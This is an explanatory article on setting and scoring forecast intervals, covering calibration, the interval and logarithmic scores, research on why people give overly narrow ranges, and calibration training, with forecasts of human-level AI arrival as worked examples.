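# Setting and judging error bars for distant, complex forecasts, including forecasts of human-level AI

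## What an interval forecast claims and how calibration is scored

A forecast of a date or quantity can be a single number or a range with a probability attached. The range carries more information because it shows how unsure the forecaster is, which is often most of what there is to know about a distant event. For example, in Forethought's *Broad Timelines* (March 2026), the philosopher Toby Ord described a forecast by Daniel Kokotajlo, a co-author of the scenario *AI 2027* who is known for expecting powerful AI soon. Kokotajlo's 80% interval for the arrival of an AI system "at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks" ran from 2027 to some point after 2050.

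That interval means he saw a 10% chance that the system would arrive before the range began, and a 10% chance that it would arrive after the range ended or never. He therefore saw a 20% chance that the truth would fall outside a span of more than two decades. He and his colleagues have since moved their dates earlier, but the March forecast still illustrates all the terms that need defining.

An interval forecast consists of a low value, a high value and a stated probability that the truth will fall between them. The two ends are usually percentiles. The forecaster gives the truth a 10% chance of falling below the 10th percentile and a 10% chance of falling above the 90th. The 50th percentile is the median, and the mode is the most probable value. Kokotajlo's mode was 2028, though he gave only a 27% chance of arrival by then, and his median was 2030. A newspaper could have correctly reported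 either year as his forecast, but its readers would not have known that he also gave some probability to dates after 2050.

A cumulative curve gives, for each year, the probability that the event has happened by then. Ord broke Kokotajlo's forecast down by US presidential term: 28% for the current one, 35% for the next, 13% for the one after and 24% for everything later. The curve therefore reaches 28% in January 2029, 63% in January 2033 and 76% in January 2037. The 80% interval runs from the year in which the curve crosses 10% to the year in which it crosses 90%. The curve may never reach 100%, since the event may never happen.

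Published forecasts often give only one or two points on the curve. In February 2026, forecasters on the prediction site Metaculus gave an average 25% chance of artificial general intelligence (AGI) by 2029 and 50% by 2033, according to 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines*. In early December 2026, Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised* showed an estimate of 15 April 2030 from about 1,900 forecasters. Neither source gives enough information to work out an 80% interval.

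### Confidence intervals, and ranges around a probability

People often call a forecaster's range a "confidence interval", but in sampling statistics that term means an interval for a fixed quantity estimated from a sample, such as the share of voters who support a party. The 95% in a 95% confidence interval describes the method, whose intervals would contain the true share in about 95% of repeated samples. *Comparing Confidence Intervals for a Binomial Proportion with the Interval Score* (2022) compares several methods for this case. An interval forecast instead concerns one future observation, and its probability is a degree of belief that the observation will fall within the range.

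A confidence interval for an average can be much narrower than a prediction interval for a single outcome. Suppose that 400 past projects took 100 days on average, with a standard deviation of 20 days. The 95% confidence interval for the average runs from about 98 to 102 days. If durations follow a bell curve, a 95% prediction interval for the next project runs from about 61 to 139 days. More data would shrink the first interval towards zero width but barely change the second. Similarly, surveying more people about the date of human-level AI gives a more precise estimate of the median answer but doesn't make the respondents any surer of the date.

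A probability for a yes-or-no event needs no further interval around it, although people often supply one. In November 2026, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) gave a 35–65% chance that AI better than top human experts at virtually all tasks would arrive before 2028. If a single forecaster thinks 35% and 65% are equally good answers, their probability is 50%, the average of the two, and they should bet as if they had said 50% outright. When 2028 comes, AI of that kind will either exist or not, and neither result can show whether "the true probability" was between 35% and 65%.

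Such a range can still show how far several people disagree, or how much an answer depends on its assumptions. An analysis by the grant-maker Open Philanthropy put the chance of AGI by the end of 2036 at about 8%, and other plausible choices of parameters gave results from 1% to 18%. That spread shows that a new argument could move the figure a long way. But anyone acting on the analysis still needs one number, the average of those results weighted by how plausible each set of assumptions is.

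### Calibration and sharpness

A forecaster's hit rate is the share of their intervals that contain the true value. Calibration is agreement between stated probabilities and outcomes, so a calibrated forecaster's 80% intervals have a hit rate near 80%. *Verifying probabilistic forecasts* (Gneiting, Raftery and colleagues, 2004) gives the matching definition for yes-or-no events, which is that events a forecaster assigns probability p should occur with relative frequency p. Overprecision means giving intervals narrower than one's knowledge justifies, which leads to a hit rate below the stated probability.

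Sharpness is how narrow the forecasts are. It depends only on the forecasts, whereas calibration depends on both the forecasts and the outcomes. Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery (2007), in *Probabilistic forecasts, calibration and sharpness*, say that forecasts should be as sharp as possible subject to calibration. They ran a simulation of 10,000 rounds. In each round, the computer drew a number to represent the current state of the weather, then drew an outcome at random from a distribution centred on that number. One forecaster saw the state and based each forecast on it. Another ignored it and issued the same long-run distribution every time. Both were calibrated, but the second forecaster's intervals were wider by a factor of √2, or about 41%, which made them less useful.

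Their simulation also included a forecaster who randomly assigned each task to one of three students. One student always aimed too high, one always aimed too low, and the third gave too wide a spread. None of the individual forecasts was right, yet the pooled record stayed within a third of a percentage point of calibration at every percentile. A good overall hit rate can result from errors that cancel out, so it is worth splitting a record by subject or forecast horizon (the time between the forecast and the date it concerns) before trusting it.

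### The interval score

Hit rates are also easy to game. Somebody who wants a hit rate of 80% can give eight absurdly wide intervals and two absurdly narrow ones. The remedy is a proper scoring rule, a score on which forecasters do best, in expectation, by reporting what they believe. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, a report that became a journal article in 2007, set out such a rule for intervals and traced the idea back to 1968. For an interval from l to u with stated probability 1 − α, the interval score is

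score = (u − l) + (2/α) × (distance by which the truth falls outside the interval)

When the outcome falls inside the interval, the second term is zero. Lower scores are better in this form. Gneiting and Raftery put a minus sign in front so that higher scores are better, but *Proper scoring rules for estimation* (2025) notes that most later work treats lower scores as better.

For an 80% interval α is 0.2, so each year of a miss costs ten points and each year of width costs one. Three invented forecasts of the same arrival date show the effect:

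| 80% interval | Arrival in 2032 | Arrival in 2036 | Arrival in 2045 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2029 to 2034 | 5 | 25 | 115 |
| 2028 to 2050 | 22 | 22 | 22 |
| 2028 to 2090 | 62 | 62 | 62 |

The narrow forecast scores best by a wide margin if the outcome falls inside its interval. If it misses by two years, it scores slightly worse than the middle forecast, and if it misses by eleven, it scores far worse than even the forecast that runs to 2090. That forecast scores 40 points worse than the middle one in every column because of extra width that was never needed.

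The factor 2/α gives forecasters a reason to report the interval they believe. For an 80% interval, moving the upper end one year later always adds one point to the penalty, but removes ten points if the truth lies beyond that year. The move therefore lowers the expected penalty as long as the forecaster thinks the chance of a later date is above 10%, so the best upper end is the forecaster's 90th percentile. The same reasoning puts the lower end at the 10th.

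Gneiting and Raftery tested the score on 100,000 simulated forecasts from each of three methods for producing 95% intervals. All three had hit rates within a tenth of a percentage point of 95%. One method, designed to minimize average width, produced intervals with an average width of 3.79, against 4.00 for the standard interval. It still scored worse, 10.64 against 9.55, because it shrank its intervals to single points when the outcome was least predictable, a flaw that neither the hit rate nor the average width would have revealed.

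One practical problem with the score is that it uses the units of the question, so a miss in dollars will outweigh a miss in years if the two are averaged. Gneiting and Raftery's theorem allows any increasing transformation of the scale. For dates, the logarithm of the waiting time is a natural choice, since being two years out matters more for an event three years away than for one thirty years away. Even so, *Calibration Scoring Rules for Practical Prediction Training* (2018) criticizes the score for giving the designer of a training exercise little freedom, because on any scale the penalty grows in step with the position of the upper end. Open-ended intervals such as "some point after 2050" are a worse problem because they have no finite width. *Beyond Conformal Predictors* (2024) scores only the finite intervals and reports the share of infinite ones separately. This is reasonable for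 an algorithm, but a human forecaster could exploit it by giving open-ended intervals on the hard questions.

A request for "an 80% range" ought to name the percentiles at its ends, because different ranges can hold 80% of the probability. For a lopsided forecast like Kokotajlo's, the shortest such range would start and end earlier than the range from the 10th to the 90th percentile. But no scoring rule can reward people for honestly reporting their shortest interval, according to work that *A review of predictive uncertainty estimation with machine learning* (2022) summarises.

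### The logarithmic score

When a forecaster gives probabilities for a set of outcomes, or a whole probability curve, the usual alternative is the logarithmic score, which is the logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. With the sign reversed and base-2 logarithms, it measures surprise in bits. An outcome given 50% scores one bit, one given 25% scores two, and one given zero scores infinitely many.

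For example, we can compare Kokotajlo's probabilities by presidential term with two other forecasts. One is an even split of 25% each, which is needlessly vague if he is right. The other is a confident forecast of 85% on the next term and 5% on each of the others.

| When the system arrives | Kokotajlo | Even split | Confident forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current term | 1.84 | 2.00 | 4.32 |
| Next term | 1.51 | 2.00 | 0.23 |
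| The term after | 2.94 | 2.00 | 4.32 |
| Later or never | 2.06 | 2.00 | 4.32 |
| Average, by Kokotajlo's own probabilities | 1.92 | 2.00 | 2.89 |

The bottom row shows what makes the rule proper. Kokotajlo cannot expect to do better by reporting something vaguer or bolder than he believes.

The difference between two forecasters' logarithmic scores is the logarithm of the factor by which the outcome should shift trust from one to the other. Gneiting and Raftery recall that the statistician I. J. Good called this difference the weight of evidence. If the system arrives in the next term, the confident forecaster gains on Kokotajlo by a factor of 0.85/0.35, or 2.4. If it arrives after the next two terms, Kokotajlo gains by a factor of 0.24/0.05, or 4.8. Such comparisons are fair only when both forecasters answered the same questions, because someone who picks predictable subjects will score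 well with little skill.

### How many forecasts a test needs

Suppose a forecaster has given twenty 90% intervals and fourteen contain the truth. Even a calibrated forecaster will sometimes do badly by luck. If the questions are independent, the binomial distribution gives the probability that a calibrated forecaster would do this badly. The table compares a calibrated forecaster with a mildly overprecise one, whose "90%" intervals contain the truth 80% of the time.

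| Hits in 20 | Chance of that few or fewer if calibrated | The same if the true hit rate is 80% |
|---|---|---|
| 17 | 32% | 79% |
| 16 | 13% | 59% |
| 15 | 4.3% | 37% |
| 14 | 1.1% | 20% |
| 13 | 0.2% | 9% |

Fourteen hits out of 20 are strong evidence of overprecision, but 17 hits are weak evidence either way, because a calibrated forecaster gets exactly 17 about 19% of the time and the mildly overprecise one about 21% of the time. A perfect record doesn't prove much either, since a calibrated forecaster gets all 20 in 12% of such tests.

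Small tests reliably detect large calibration errors but often miss smaller ones. If we flag forecasters who score 15 hits or fewer, we catch one whose true hit rate is 50% more than 99% of the time. Untrained people commonly fall short by that much. We catch a forecaster whose true hit rate is 80% only 37% of the time, though this rises to about 87% with 100 questions and an equally strict cutoff. We can get more information from a short list of questions by recording the percentile at which each outcome landed, instead of just hit or miss. For a calibrated forecaster, those percentiles should spread evenly from 0 to 100.

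### Questions that share a cause

These calculations assume that the questions are independent, but forecasts about one field seldom are. Suppose the twenty questions fall into four groups of five, and within each group the intervals all hit or all miss together. A calibrated forecaster then has 14 hits or fewer whenever two or more groups miss, which happens 5.2% of the time instead of 1.1%. The chance of 15 or fewer rises from 4.3% to 34%. More generally, if ρ is the correlation between any two misses, n questions give about as much information as n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent ones, so twenty questions with a correlation of 0.3 give about as much as three independent questions.

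Errors in AI forecasts are clearly correlated, because a general change of pace affects nearly all of the forecasts at once. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) argues that almost everyone expected slower progress than occurred over the 18 months to October 2026. If a forecaster missed thirty times in that period, all thirty misses may come from the same mistake.

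Agreement between methods raises the same difficulty. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (August 2026), Kokotajlo was struck that three ways of predicting when AI would take over coding gave much the same date, and he became slightly more confident. The methods extrapolated the length of the coding tasks that AI can finish, the speed-up that AI gives to programmers, and the revenue of the leading AI company. Their agreement counts for something because they use different data. But all three series reflect the same recent burst of progress, and the same people chose the parameters for each. Kokotajlo and his co-authors acknowledged that they might have leaned towards their existing views without noticing. I. J. Good's weights of evidence add up only when the pieces of evidence are independent, so agreement between these methods deserves less weight than agreement between three independent ones.

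### A single event

Human-level AI will arrive at most once. When the date is known, anyone can score the forecasts of it and say who did better, but one outcome can't show whether a forecaster is calibrated. Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery define calibration as a property of a sequence of forecasts and outcomes, in the limit as the sequence grows without end. A sequence of one has a hit rate of either 0% or 100%. Even a perfectly calibrated forecaster will miss with one 80% interval in five, and a reckless one who names a single year will sometimes be right.

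Kokotajlo's team reported a surprise in November. Less than three months earlier, the boldest of their model-based forecasts had given a probability of under 4% that AI would be speeding up AI progress by a factor of at least 1.7 in November 2026. Lifland and colleagues then calculated from estimates by the AI evaluator METR that the factor was about 1.7. On the logarithmic score, the model's penalty for that outcome is more than 4.6 bits, and a rival who had given it 40% would gain on the model by a factor of over ten. This is a good reason to doubt the model, but one such surprise does not establish that it was overprecise, because events to which a calibrated forecaster gives 4% still happen one time in 25. The team kept the model's existing settings, set aside the simulated futures that did not match METR's estimates, and looked for what had gone wrong without reaching strong conclusions.

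Forecasts of human-level AI may take a long time to score. If the system has not arrived by 2040, Kokotajlo's March interval will be neither a hit nor a miss, and its upper end will stay untested until after 2050. The team's more recent forecasts also assume that nobody deliberately slows AI development, so a government-imposed pause would leave them with no outcome to score. To decide now whether to trust a forecaster's range for human-level AI, a reader has to look at that person's record on many other reasonably independent questions that are already settled, and then judge how much of the skill carries over.

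## Why untrained people give intervals that are too narrow

Most people give intervals that are too narrow, even on questions whose answers are already known. McKenzie, Liersch and Yaniv (2008), in *Overconfidence in interval estimates*, reviewed earlier studies in which 90% intervals typically contained the truth only 30% to 60% of the time. Moore and Healy (2008), in *Trouble With Overconfidence*, call this error overprecision and distinguish it from overrating one's own performance and from overrating oneself relative to others.

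### Experts and novices

People who know a subject also give intervals that are too narrow. McKenzie and his co-authors gave the same 40 questions to 92 students at the University of California, San Diego (UCSD) and 43 information technology (IT) professionals. Half of the questions were about the university and half were about the IT industry, so each group was expert on one half and novice on the other. Some questions asked for a percentage, such as the share of UCSD students who came from San Diego, and others for a quantity, such as IBM's revenue. Everyone gave 90% intervals, and the instructions told them to expect about four misses in 40. They missed about 24. The hit rate was 41% on the percentage questions and 39% on the quantity questions.

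On the percentage questions, experts had a hit rate of 44% and novices 41%, a gap small enough to be chance. The experts' intervals were better centred on the truth, which raises the hit rate, but also narrower, which lowers it, and the two effects nearly cancelled out. On the questions about quantities, experts did somewhat better, at 43% to 36%, mainly because the students' intervals were much too narrow for the IT industry's very large figures. The average answer was over 27 billion for those IT questions and about 12,000 for the UCSD questions.

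The researchers then asked 136 other students to predict the results for the percentage questions. They were roughly right about novices, predicting a hit rate of about 48%, but their prediction of about 75% for experts was far too high. McKenzie and colleagues suggest that people learn about width more easily than about calibration because they can see immediately how narrow an interval is, but can measure a hit rate only once they know the answers to many questions.

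Professionals who forecast in their own field also tend to give intervals that are too narrow. In one study, currency experts and well-informed novices gave 90% intervals for exchange rates a day or a week ahead, and both groups' intervals contained the actual rate only 40% to 56% of the time. Auditors did much better in another study, where their 98% intervals contained the true value 93% of the time, but the experimenters had first trained them to use probability distributions. An AI researcher's interval for the arrival of human-level AI may be better centred than a layperson's, but expertise alone is no reason to trust its stated probability.

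### Asking for a range or for its two ends

The wording of the request affects the hit rate. Suppose a researcher wants an 80% interval for the year of the first hot-air balloon flight. The researcher can ask for a range that the person is 80% sure contains the answer, or ask separately for a year that has a 90% chance of being too early and a year that has a 90% chance of being too late. Both requests should produce much the same interval, but when Soll and Klayman (2004) compared them, in an earlier paper also titled *Overconfidence in interval estimates*, the hit rate was 39% for people who gave a range and 57% for people who gave the two ends separately. Soll and Klayman suggested that answering two questions makes people search their knowledge twice.

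Even a 57% hit rate is well short of 80%. Soll and Klayman also found that people's intervals were sometimes only 40% as wide as they needed to be. If errors follow a bell curve, shrinking intervals to 40% of their proper width cuts the hit rate of 80% intervals to 39% and that of 90% intervals to 49%, which is about what experiments find. Overconfidence was much smaller when people chose between two possible answers and said how sure they were, so a good explanation has to account for both the narrow intervals and the difference between formats.

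### A small sample of remembered cases

Juslin, Winman and Hansson (2007), in *The naïve intuitive statistician*, propose that people accurately describe the information they have, but wrongly assume that it represents the whole population. For example, suppose someone forecasting the length of a project remembers five similar projects, and gives the shortest and longest lengths as a 90% interval. If all six projects are random draws from the same population, the new one is equally likely to have any rank from shortest to longest. It therefore has a two in six chance of falling outside the interval, so the hit rate is only 67%. With three remembered projects, it would be 50%. The forecaster would need to remember 19 projects to reach 90%.

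The same five projects are a better guide if the researcher names a range and asks how likely the new project is to fall inside it. The forecaster can then answer with the share of the five that fall inside, which is right on average over many such samples. This fits *Naïve Sampling and Format Dependence in Subjective Probability Calibration* (Hansson, Juslin and Winman, 2003), which describes people as fairly realistic when they judge probabilities but extremely overconfident when they produce intervals themselves.

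In four experiments on single best guesses, Lindskog, Winman and Juslin (2013) found further support for the idea that people draw a small sample, limited by short-term memory. A model based on this idea predicted participants' answers better than one in which they had learned the whole distribution. Participants sometimes even guessed values that, when questioned, they knew to be the least probable. This is easier to explain if people rely on the few cases that come to mind than if they consult everything they know.

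### Anchoring and random error

An older explanation is that people anchor on a best guess and don't move far enough away from it. If that were the main cause, asking for a best guess first should make intervals narrower. Block and Harper (1991) tested this idea in *Overconfidence in Estimation*, and Haran's doctoral dissertation, *Subjective Probability Interval Estimates*, lists their procedure among those that modestly reduced overprecision. This counts against anchoring, though not decisively, since people may form a best guess without being asked.

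People also make random errors in judging their own uncertainty, and these lower the hit rate even if the errors average out to zero. For example, if a project's duration follows a bell curve with an average of 100 days and a standard deviation of 20, the correct 90% interval runs from 67 to 133 days, with a 5% chance of a miss on each side. If a forecaster sets each end 20 days too low or too high, with equal odds, the lower end will be at 47 or 87 days. At 47, the chance that the project finishes before the interval begins falls from 5% to 0.4%, but at 87 it rises to 26%. The average is about 13%, and the same happens at the upper end, so the hit rate drops from 90% to about 74%. Moving an end inward adds more misses than moving it outward removes, because outcomes are more common towards the middle of the curve.

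Even with errors that large, the hit rate would be far above the 40% or so that McKenzie and his colleagues measured. Soll and Klayman likewise found that random variation in width contributed to overprecision, but that a systematic tendency to give narrow intervals was the main cause.

### The wish to be informative

A narrow interval is more useful than a wide one if it is right, and sometimes even if it is slightly wrong. McKenzie and colleagues compare two estimates of a house's selling price, $480,000 to $520,000 and $200,000 to $800,000. If the house sells for $525,000, only the wide estimate contains the price, but many people would still prefer the narrow one. Yaniv and Foster had earlier shown that people care about both accuracy and informativeness when giving and judging intervals.

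The philosophers Dorst and Mandelkern build on this idea in an online essay. They argue that people asked for a 90% interval guess as they would in conversation, where someone who expects to arrive for dinner at about half past five does not say "between 5 and 8". They point to a study in which 99% intervals were not significantly wider than 75% intervals, though on a bell curve they should be more than twice as wide. People also doubt their own intervals. In another study cited in the essay, participants gave ten 90% intervals each and then estimated, on average, that six of the ten were right. *Inferring uncertainty from interval estimates* describes a similar experiment by Teigen and Jørgensen, whose participants put the chance that an interval was right at about 50%.

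A small sample of remembered cases could also produce both results. Someone who remembers only five cases has nothing more extreme to draw on when a researcher asks for a 99% interval instead of a 75% one. If they later think of five new cases, on average only two thirds of those will fall inside the old range. A better test would be to ask for 20% intervals, which should be too wide if people give their ordinary guess whatever level is requested. Dorst and Mandelkern have heard of unpublished studies with that result, but only at third hand.

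Forecasters who narrow their intervals to please an audience may gain little by it. Gaertig and Simmons (2023) showed people an adviser's best guess, either alone or with an interval around it. In all but one of their studies, people were more inclined to follow the advice when it came with an interval, and using a 95% interval rather than a 75% one made no difference.

### Splitting the whole range into bins

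Haran, Moore and Morewedge (2010), in *A simple remedy for overprecision in judgment*, proposed a method that never asks for an interval directly. They called it Subjective Probability Interval Estimates, or SPIES. To produce a 90% interval:

1. Divide the whole range of possible values into bins, with an open-ended bin at each extreme if the scale has no natural limits.
2. Give each bin a probability, so that they add up to 100%.
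3. Start with the most probable bin and add its neighbours, as long as the total does not exceed 90%.
4. Add as much of the next bin as it takes to reach 90%.

*Does Constructing a Belief Distribution Truly Reduce Overconfidence?* (Hu and Simmons, 2023) gives an example in which a forecaster predicts a percentage. The forecaster assigns 8% probability to the bin from 41 to 50, 23% to 51 to 60, 48% to 61 to 70 and 21% to 71 to 80. To build a 90% interval, the rule takes the most probable bins first. The top two hold 71%, so it needs 19 of the 21 percentage points in the bin from 71 to 80, and the interval runs from about 51 to 79. This rule favours short intervals. A forecaster who wants the 5th and 95th percentiles, which are the ends that the interval score rewards, can instead cut 5% from each side of the distribution, which gives an interval from about 46 to 78.

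SPIES produced higher hit rates than ordinary 90% intervals in all three of the original experiments:

| Question | Participants | Ordinary 90% intervals | SPIES |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature in Pittsburgh a month ahead | 103 | 74% | 88% |
| Temperature in Washington a month ahead | 116 | 29% | 74% |
| Years in which US presidents were first elected | 334 | 54% | 77% |

The experiment on presidents is the strongest evidence because it had 16 separate answers. In each weather experiment, everyone was forecasting nearly the same few days, so an unusual spell of weather would have made many people's intervals miss at once. For the presidents, SPIES intervals were twice as wide as ordinary ones, at 36 years against 18, but their hit rate was still 13 points short of 90%. SPIES intervals were not significantly better centred than ordinary ones. The Pittsburgh participants also gave the two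 ends of an interval separately, and their hit rate was 74%, no better than when they were asked for a range.

Hu and Simmons doubted that the bins made anyone less confident. Someone faced with a row of empty bins may feel obliged to put something in most of them, including bins they consider impossible. To test this, they had people predict sports results or the preferences of other survey respondents. Some participants filled in bins, and then everyone answered the same questions about how sure they were of their best guess. Across ten studies, filling in the bins usually raised confidence and never significantly lowered it. In two of the studies, some participants first marked the bins they thought possible, and more than 60% of them then gave probability to bins they had not marked. Intervals calculated from the bins were still wider than ordinary ones in most of the studies that compared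 them.

It is also unclear whether using SPIES improves the ordinary intervals people give afterward. Haran and colleagues found that people who had used SPIES for eight presidents gave ordinary intervals averaging 21 years wide for the next eight, compared with 16 years for people who had not yet used it. Hu and Simmons could not replicate this effect, and in Haran's later experiments it appeared only under some conditions. SPIES is still a good way to get a wider interval from someone, but there is little reason to expect their next ordinary interval to be better.

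### How much comes from the method of asking

Dorst and Mandelkern object to explaining overprecision as a general excess of confidence, because whether it appears depends on how researchers ask. When people answer questions and state how sure they are of each answer, studies usually find the hard-easy effect. Of the answers people are 90% sure of, fewer than 90% are correct on hard tests and more than 90% are correct on easy tests. Studies that ask for intervals, by contrast, almost never find people underconfident. *Overconfidence over the lifespan* (Prims and Moore, 2017) also found a difference between formats, with people's certainty increasing with age when they assigned probabilities, but not when they gave intervals or percentiles.

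The hard-easy effect can appear even when people are not overconfident on average. Suppose someone can't tell hard questions from easy ones, reports 75% confidence in every answer, and is right 75% of the time overall. This person will look overconfident by 15 points on a hard test where they get 60% right, and underconfident by 15 points on an easy test where they get 90% right. A researcher who chooses mostly hard questions will therefore find overconfidence in someone who has none on average.

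Some overconfidence remains even when people have no reason to be informative. Hu and Simmons asked American football fans to predict how many points a team would score and to give the probability that they were within five points. The average answer was 60.5%, but only 37.7% of the predictions were that close. Another group picked the winners of games and put their chances of being right at 69% on average, but they were right 60% of the time. These questions were hard, so the results do not show that people are overconfident about everything, but forecasts of distant events are hard too.

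People's estimates of their own hit rates also help separate the two causes. McKenzie and his co-authors report that these estimates consistently fall between the stated probability and the true hit rate. Suppose people give 90% intervals, expect 60% of them to be right, and are right 45% of the time. Then 30 points of the 45-point shortfall come from giving intervals they don't expect to be right 90% of the time, and the other 15 come from genuine overconfidence. We can't expect better questions to remove that overconfidence. One format for experts asks for a low value, a high value and a best guess, and only then for their confidence in the interval. Even with this format, the hit rate for 80% intervals was 68%, according to a result quoted in *How To Survey Confidence*.

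One of the two philosophers, replying to a reader, added that most of these studies did not reward participants for giving calibrated intervals, and said he knew of no study that had found a way to do so. The interval score is one way to do it. An experiment that explained the score to participants and paid them according to it would show how much overprecision remains when overly narrow intervals reduce their pay.

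We can't correct people's intervals afterwards by multiplying every width by a fixed number, because the right number varies too much. Soll and Klayman's narrowest intervals needed to be 2.5 times as wide, while Dorst and Mandelkern cite estimates of between 5 and 17 times. The psychologist Jonathan Baron doubts that any such correction can work reliably. In comments quoted in *An idea for getting approximately calibrated 50% subjective probability ranges* (2025), he calls overprecision a psychological problem and expects more from psychological remedies than from mathematical ones.

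## What calibration training changes

Calibration training is meant to correct overprecision through practice and feedback. People answer a batch of questions, find out how many of their intervals contained the truth, adjust, and try again. In most trials, this makes people less confident, which raises the hit rate of those whose intervals start out far too narrow. There is much less evidence that training teaches people which questions need the widest intervals, or that it helps with subjects they have not practised on.

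### A training session

Kelly and Mandel, in *The effect of calibration training on the calibration of intelligence analysts' judgments* (2024), tested an online course sold by the consulting firm Hubbard Decision Research. It takes three to four hours and includes six tests, with 100 true-or-false questions and 100 questions that call for a 90% interval. Participants learn to answer each interval question in four steps:

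1. Start with an extremely wide interval, so that adjusting it means narrowing it.
2. Compare each end of the interval with a bet on a wheel.
3. Assume that the interval is wrong, and think of reasons why the truth might lie outside it.
4. Make any correction that earlier test results call for, such as widening the interval further after too many misses.

The second step is the equivalent-bet test. The forecaster imagines choosing between two bets that could each win $1,000. The first wins if the true value is below the upper end of their 90% interval. The second wins if a spinning wheel stops on a section covering 95% of the wheel. The section is that size because a 90% interval should leave a 5% chance beyond each end. A forecaster who prefers the wheel must think there is less than a 95% chance that the true value is below the upper end and should raise it, while one who prefers the first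 bet should lower it. The upper end is in the right place when the two bets look equally good, and the lower end can be set the same way. Comparing the whole interval with a 90% wheel is quicker, but doesn't show which end to move.

For example, Kelly and Mandel asked for the population of Toronto in 2020, counting the whole continuous urban area. A forecaster who remembers that Toronto has nearly three million people might answer 2.5 to 4 million before training. After training, she might start with 1 to 20 million. She would much rather bet on a population below 20 million than spin the wheel, so she lowers the upper end to 10 million and then to 6 million, where she has no preference. In the same way, she raises the lower end to 2.5 million.

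She then assumes that the truth is above 6 million and asks why that might be. The number she remembers may leave out the suburbs, so she raises the upper end to 8 million. The United Nations figure was about 6.2 million. Her untrained interval would have missed it by 2.2 million, for an interval score of 45.5 (a width of 1.5 plus 20 points for each million of the miss). Her new interval scores 5.5. If the answer had been 2.9 million, the untrained interval would have scored better, 1.5 against 5.5, because both intervals would have contained the answer and the new one is wider.

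After each test, participants see the correct answers and their hit rate. The course materials describe 17 to 19 hits in 20 as typical of a calibrated person, who would score in that range about three quarters of the time. They describe a score below 14 as a sign of overconfidence, but a mildly overprecise person will rarely score that low.

The equivalent bet can correct only part of the usual error. People who don't expect their 90% intervals to be right that often should notice that they prefer the wheel. But people who are truly overconfident will find the two bets equally attractive while their intervals are still too narrow. According to the course, most people prefer the wheel at first and then widen their intervals too little, as we would expect if both causes contribute.

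### Wider intervals, better hit rates and better accuracy

Kelly and Mandel tested 70 Canadian intelligence analysts about a week before the course and a couple of days after it. Each test had 20 interval questions and 20 true-or-false questions about city populations. On the interval questions, the gap between the analysts' hit rates and 90% shrank by 1.05 standard deviations of the individual changes, a large effect. The published averages and test statistics imply that the hit rate rose from about 38% to about 74%. The trial had no untrained comparison group, so some of the gain may have come from taking a similar test twice.

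A higher hit rate shows that the intervals' hit rate moved closer to their stated probability, but not that the analysts knew any more about cities. The table shows the difference between better calibration and knowing more for an invented forecaster whose errors follow a bell curve. Widths and scores are in units of the standard deviation of those errors, and lower scores are better.

| Forecaster | Width of 90% interval | Hit rate | Average interval score |
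|---|---|---|---|
| Very narrow intervals | 1.0 | 38% | 9.0 |
| Same knowledge, wider intervals | 2.3 | 74% | 4.9 |
| Same knowledge, calibrated | 3.3 | 90% | 4.1 |
| Errors half as large, calibrated | 1.6 | 90% | 2.1 |

Widening the intervals as much as the analysts did provides most of the benefit of better calibration. The forecaster needs to know more about the subject to get from the third row to the fourth.

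Stone and Opel (2000), in *Training to Improve Calibration and Discrimination*, separated these two kinds of improvement in an experiment with 84 students who knew little about art. For each of 100 slides of artworks, the students gave the probability that the work came from the later of two periods. One group then saw a graph of their own calibration and discussed it with an experimenter for a few minutes. Another group heard a half-hour lecture on art history, and a third did an unrelated task. All of them then judged 100 new slides. The table gives the results for the harder half of the slides. Overconfidence is average confidence minus the percentage of correct answers. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the probability and the outcome, so lower is better.

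| Training | Correct answers | Overconfidence | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feedback on own calibration | 56% → 58% | 19 → 11 points | 0.293 → 0.259 |
| Art history lecture | 57% → 71% | 18 → 18 points | 0.287 → 0.233 |
| Neither | 58% → 60% | 19 → 17 points | 0.286 → 0.273 |

Feedback made students less overconfident without teaching them any art history, mainly because they gave fewer answers of 0% and 100%. The lecture taught them a lot, but their confidence rose as fast as their accuracy. On the easier slides it rose faster, and their overconfidence went from 4 points to 11. Their Brier scores still improved. Stone and Opel suggest that the lecturer presented the signs of each period as fairly definite rules, and that students reasonably assumed they had learned more than they had. Reading a lot about AI before forecasting its progress could have the same effect, improving the forecast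 while making the forecaster too sure of it.

### How reliable the effect is

The best-known training experiments are older and used two-choice questions instead of intervals. In *Training for calibration*, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1980) gave people 11 sessions of 200 questions, with detailed feedback after each session. People improved considerably, but almost all of the improvement came after the first round of feedback. A three-session version produced the same pattern. About a third of the participants used probabilities quite well on some tasks before any training.

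Feedback has also helped people forecasting real events. In *The effects of feedback and training on the performance of probability forecasters* (1992), Benson and Önkal had people make 55 forecasts of football games in each of four sessions. Those who received feedback on their calibration became better calibrated. In a four-year geopolitical forecasting tournament, less than an hour of training improved Brier scores by 6% to 11% compared with untrained forecasters, according to *Developing expert political judgment* (2016). That training covered probabilistic reasoning in general, so we can't attribute the whole gain to better calibration. But in *Confidence Calibration in a Multiyear Geopolitical Forecasting Competition* (2017), Moore, Swift and colleagues found that training was associated with less overconfidence.

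Short, automated training has a weaker record. *Calibration training for improving probabilistic judgments using an interactive app* (Gruetzemacher, Lee and Paradice, 2023) describes a tournament in which 153 business students made 52 forecasts about American college football over 11 weeks. Less than 30 minutes with the more challenging version of the app modestly improved calibration and Brier scores. The researchers estimated this effect by comparing students with similar characteristics, and describe the result as only a proof of concept.

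Two later, larger experiments found no benefit from a similar kind of training. Martin and Mandel (2025), in *Calibration Feedback With the Practical Scoring Rule Does Not Improve Calibration*, asked 610 people in one experiment and 871 in the other which of two urban areas had the larger population, and how sure they were of their answer. Some participants learned whether each answer was right. Others also received a score for each answer and, after each block of questions, a summary of their over- or underconfidence. Neither group became better calibrated. Martin and Mandel note that the methods that have worked usually involve intensive sessions with an experienced trainer. Their result doesn't contradict the older experiments, but it is a good reason not to expect much from a quiz that only displays a score.

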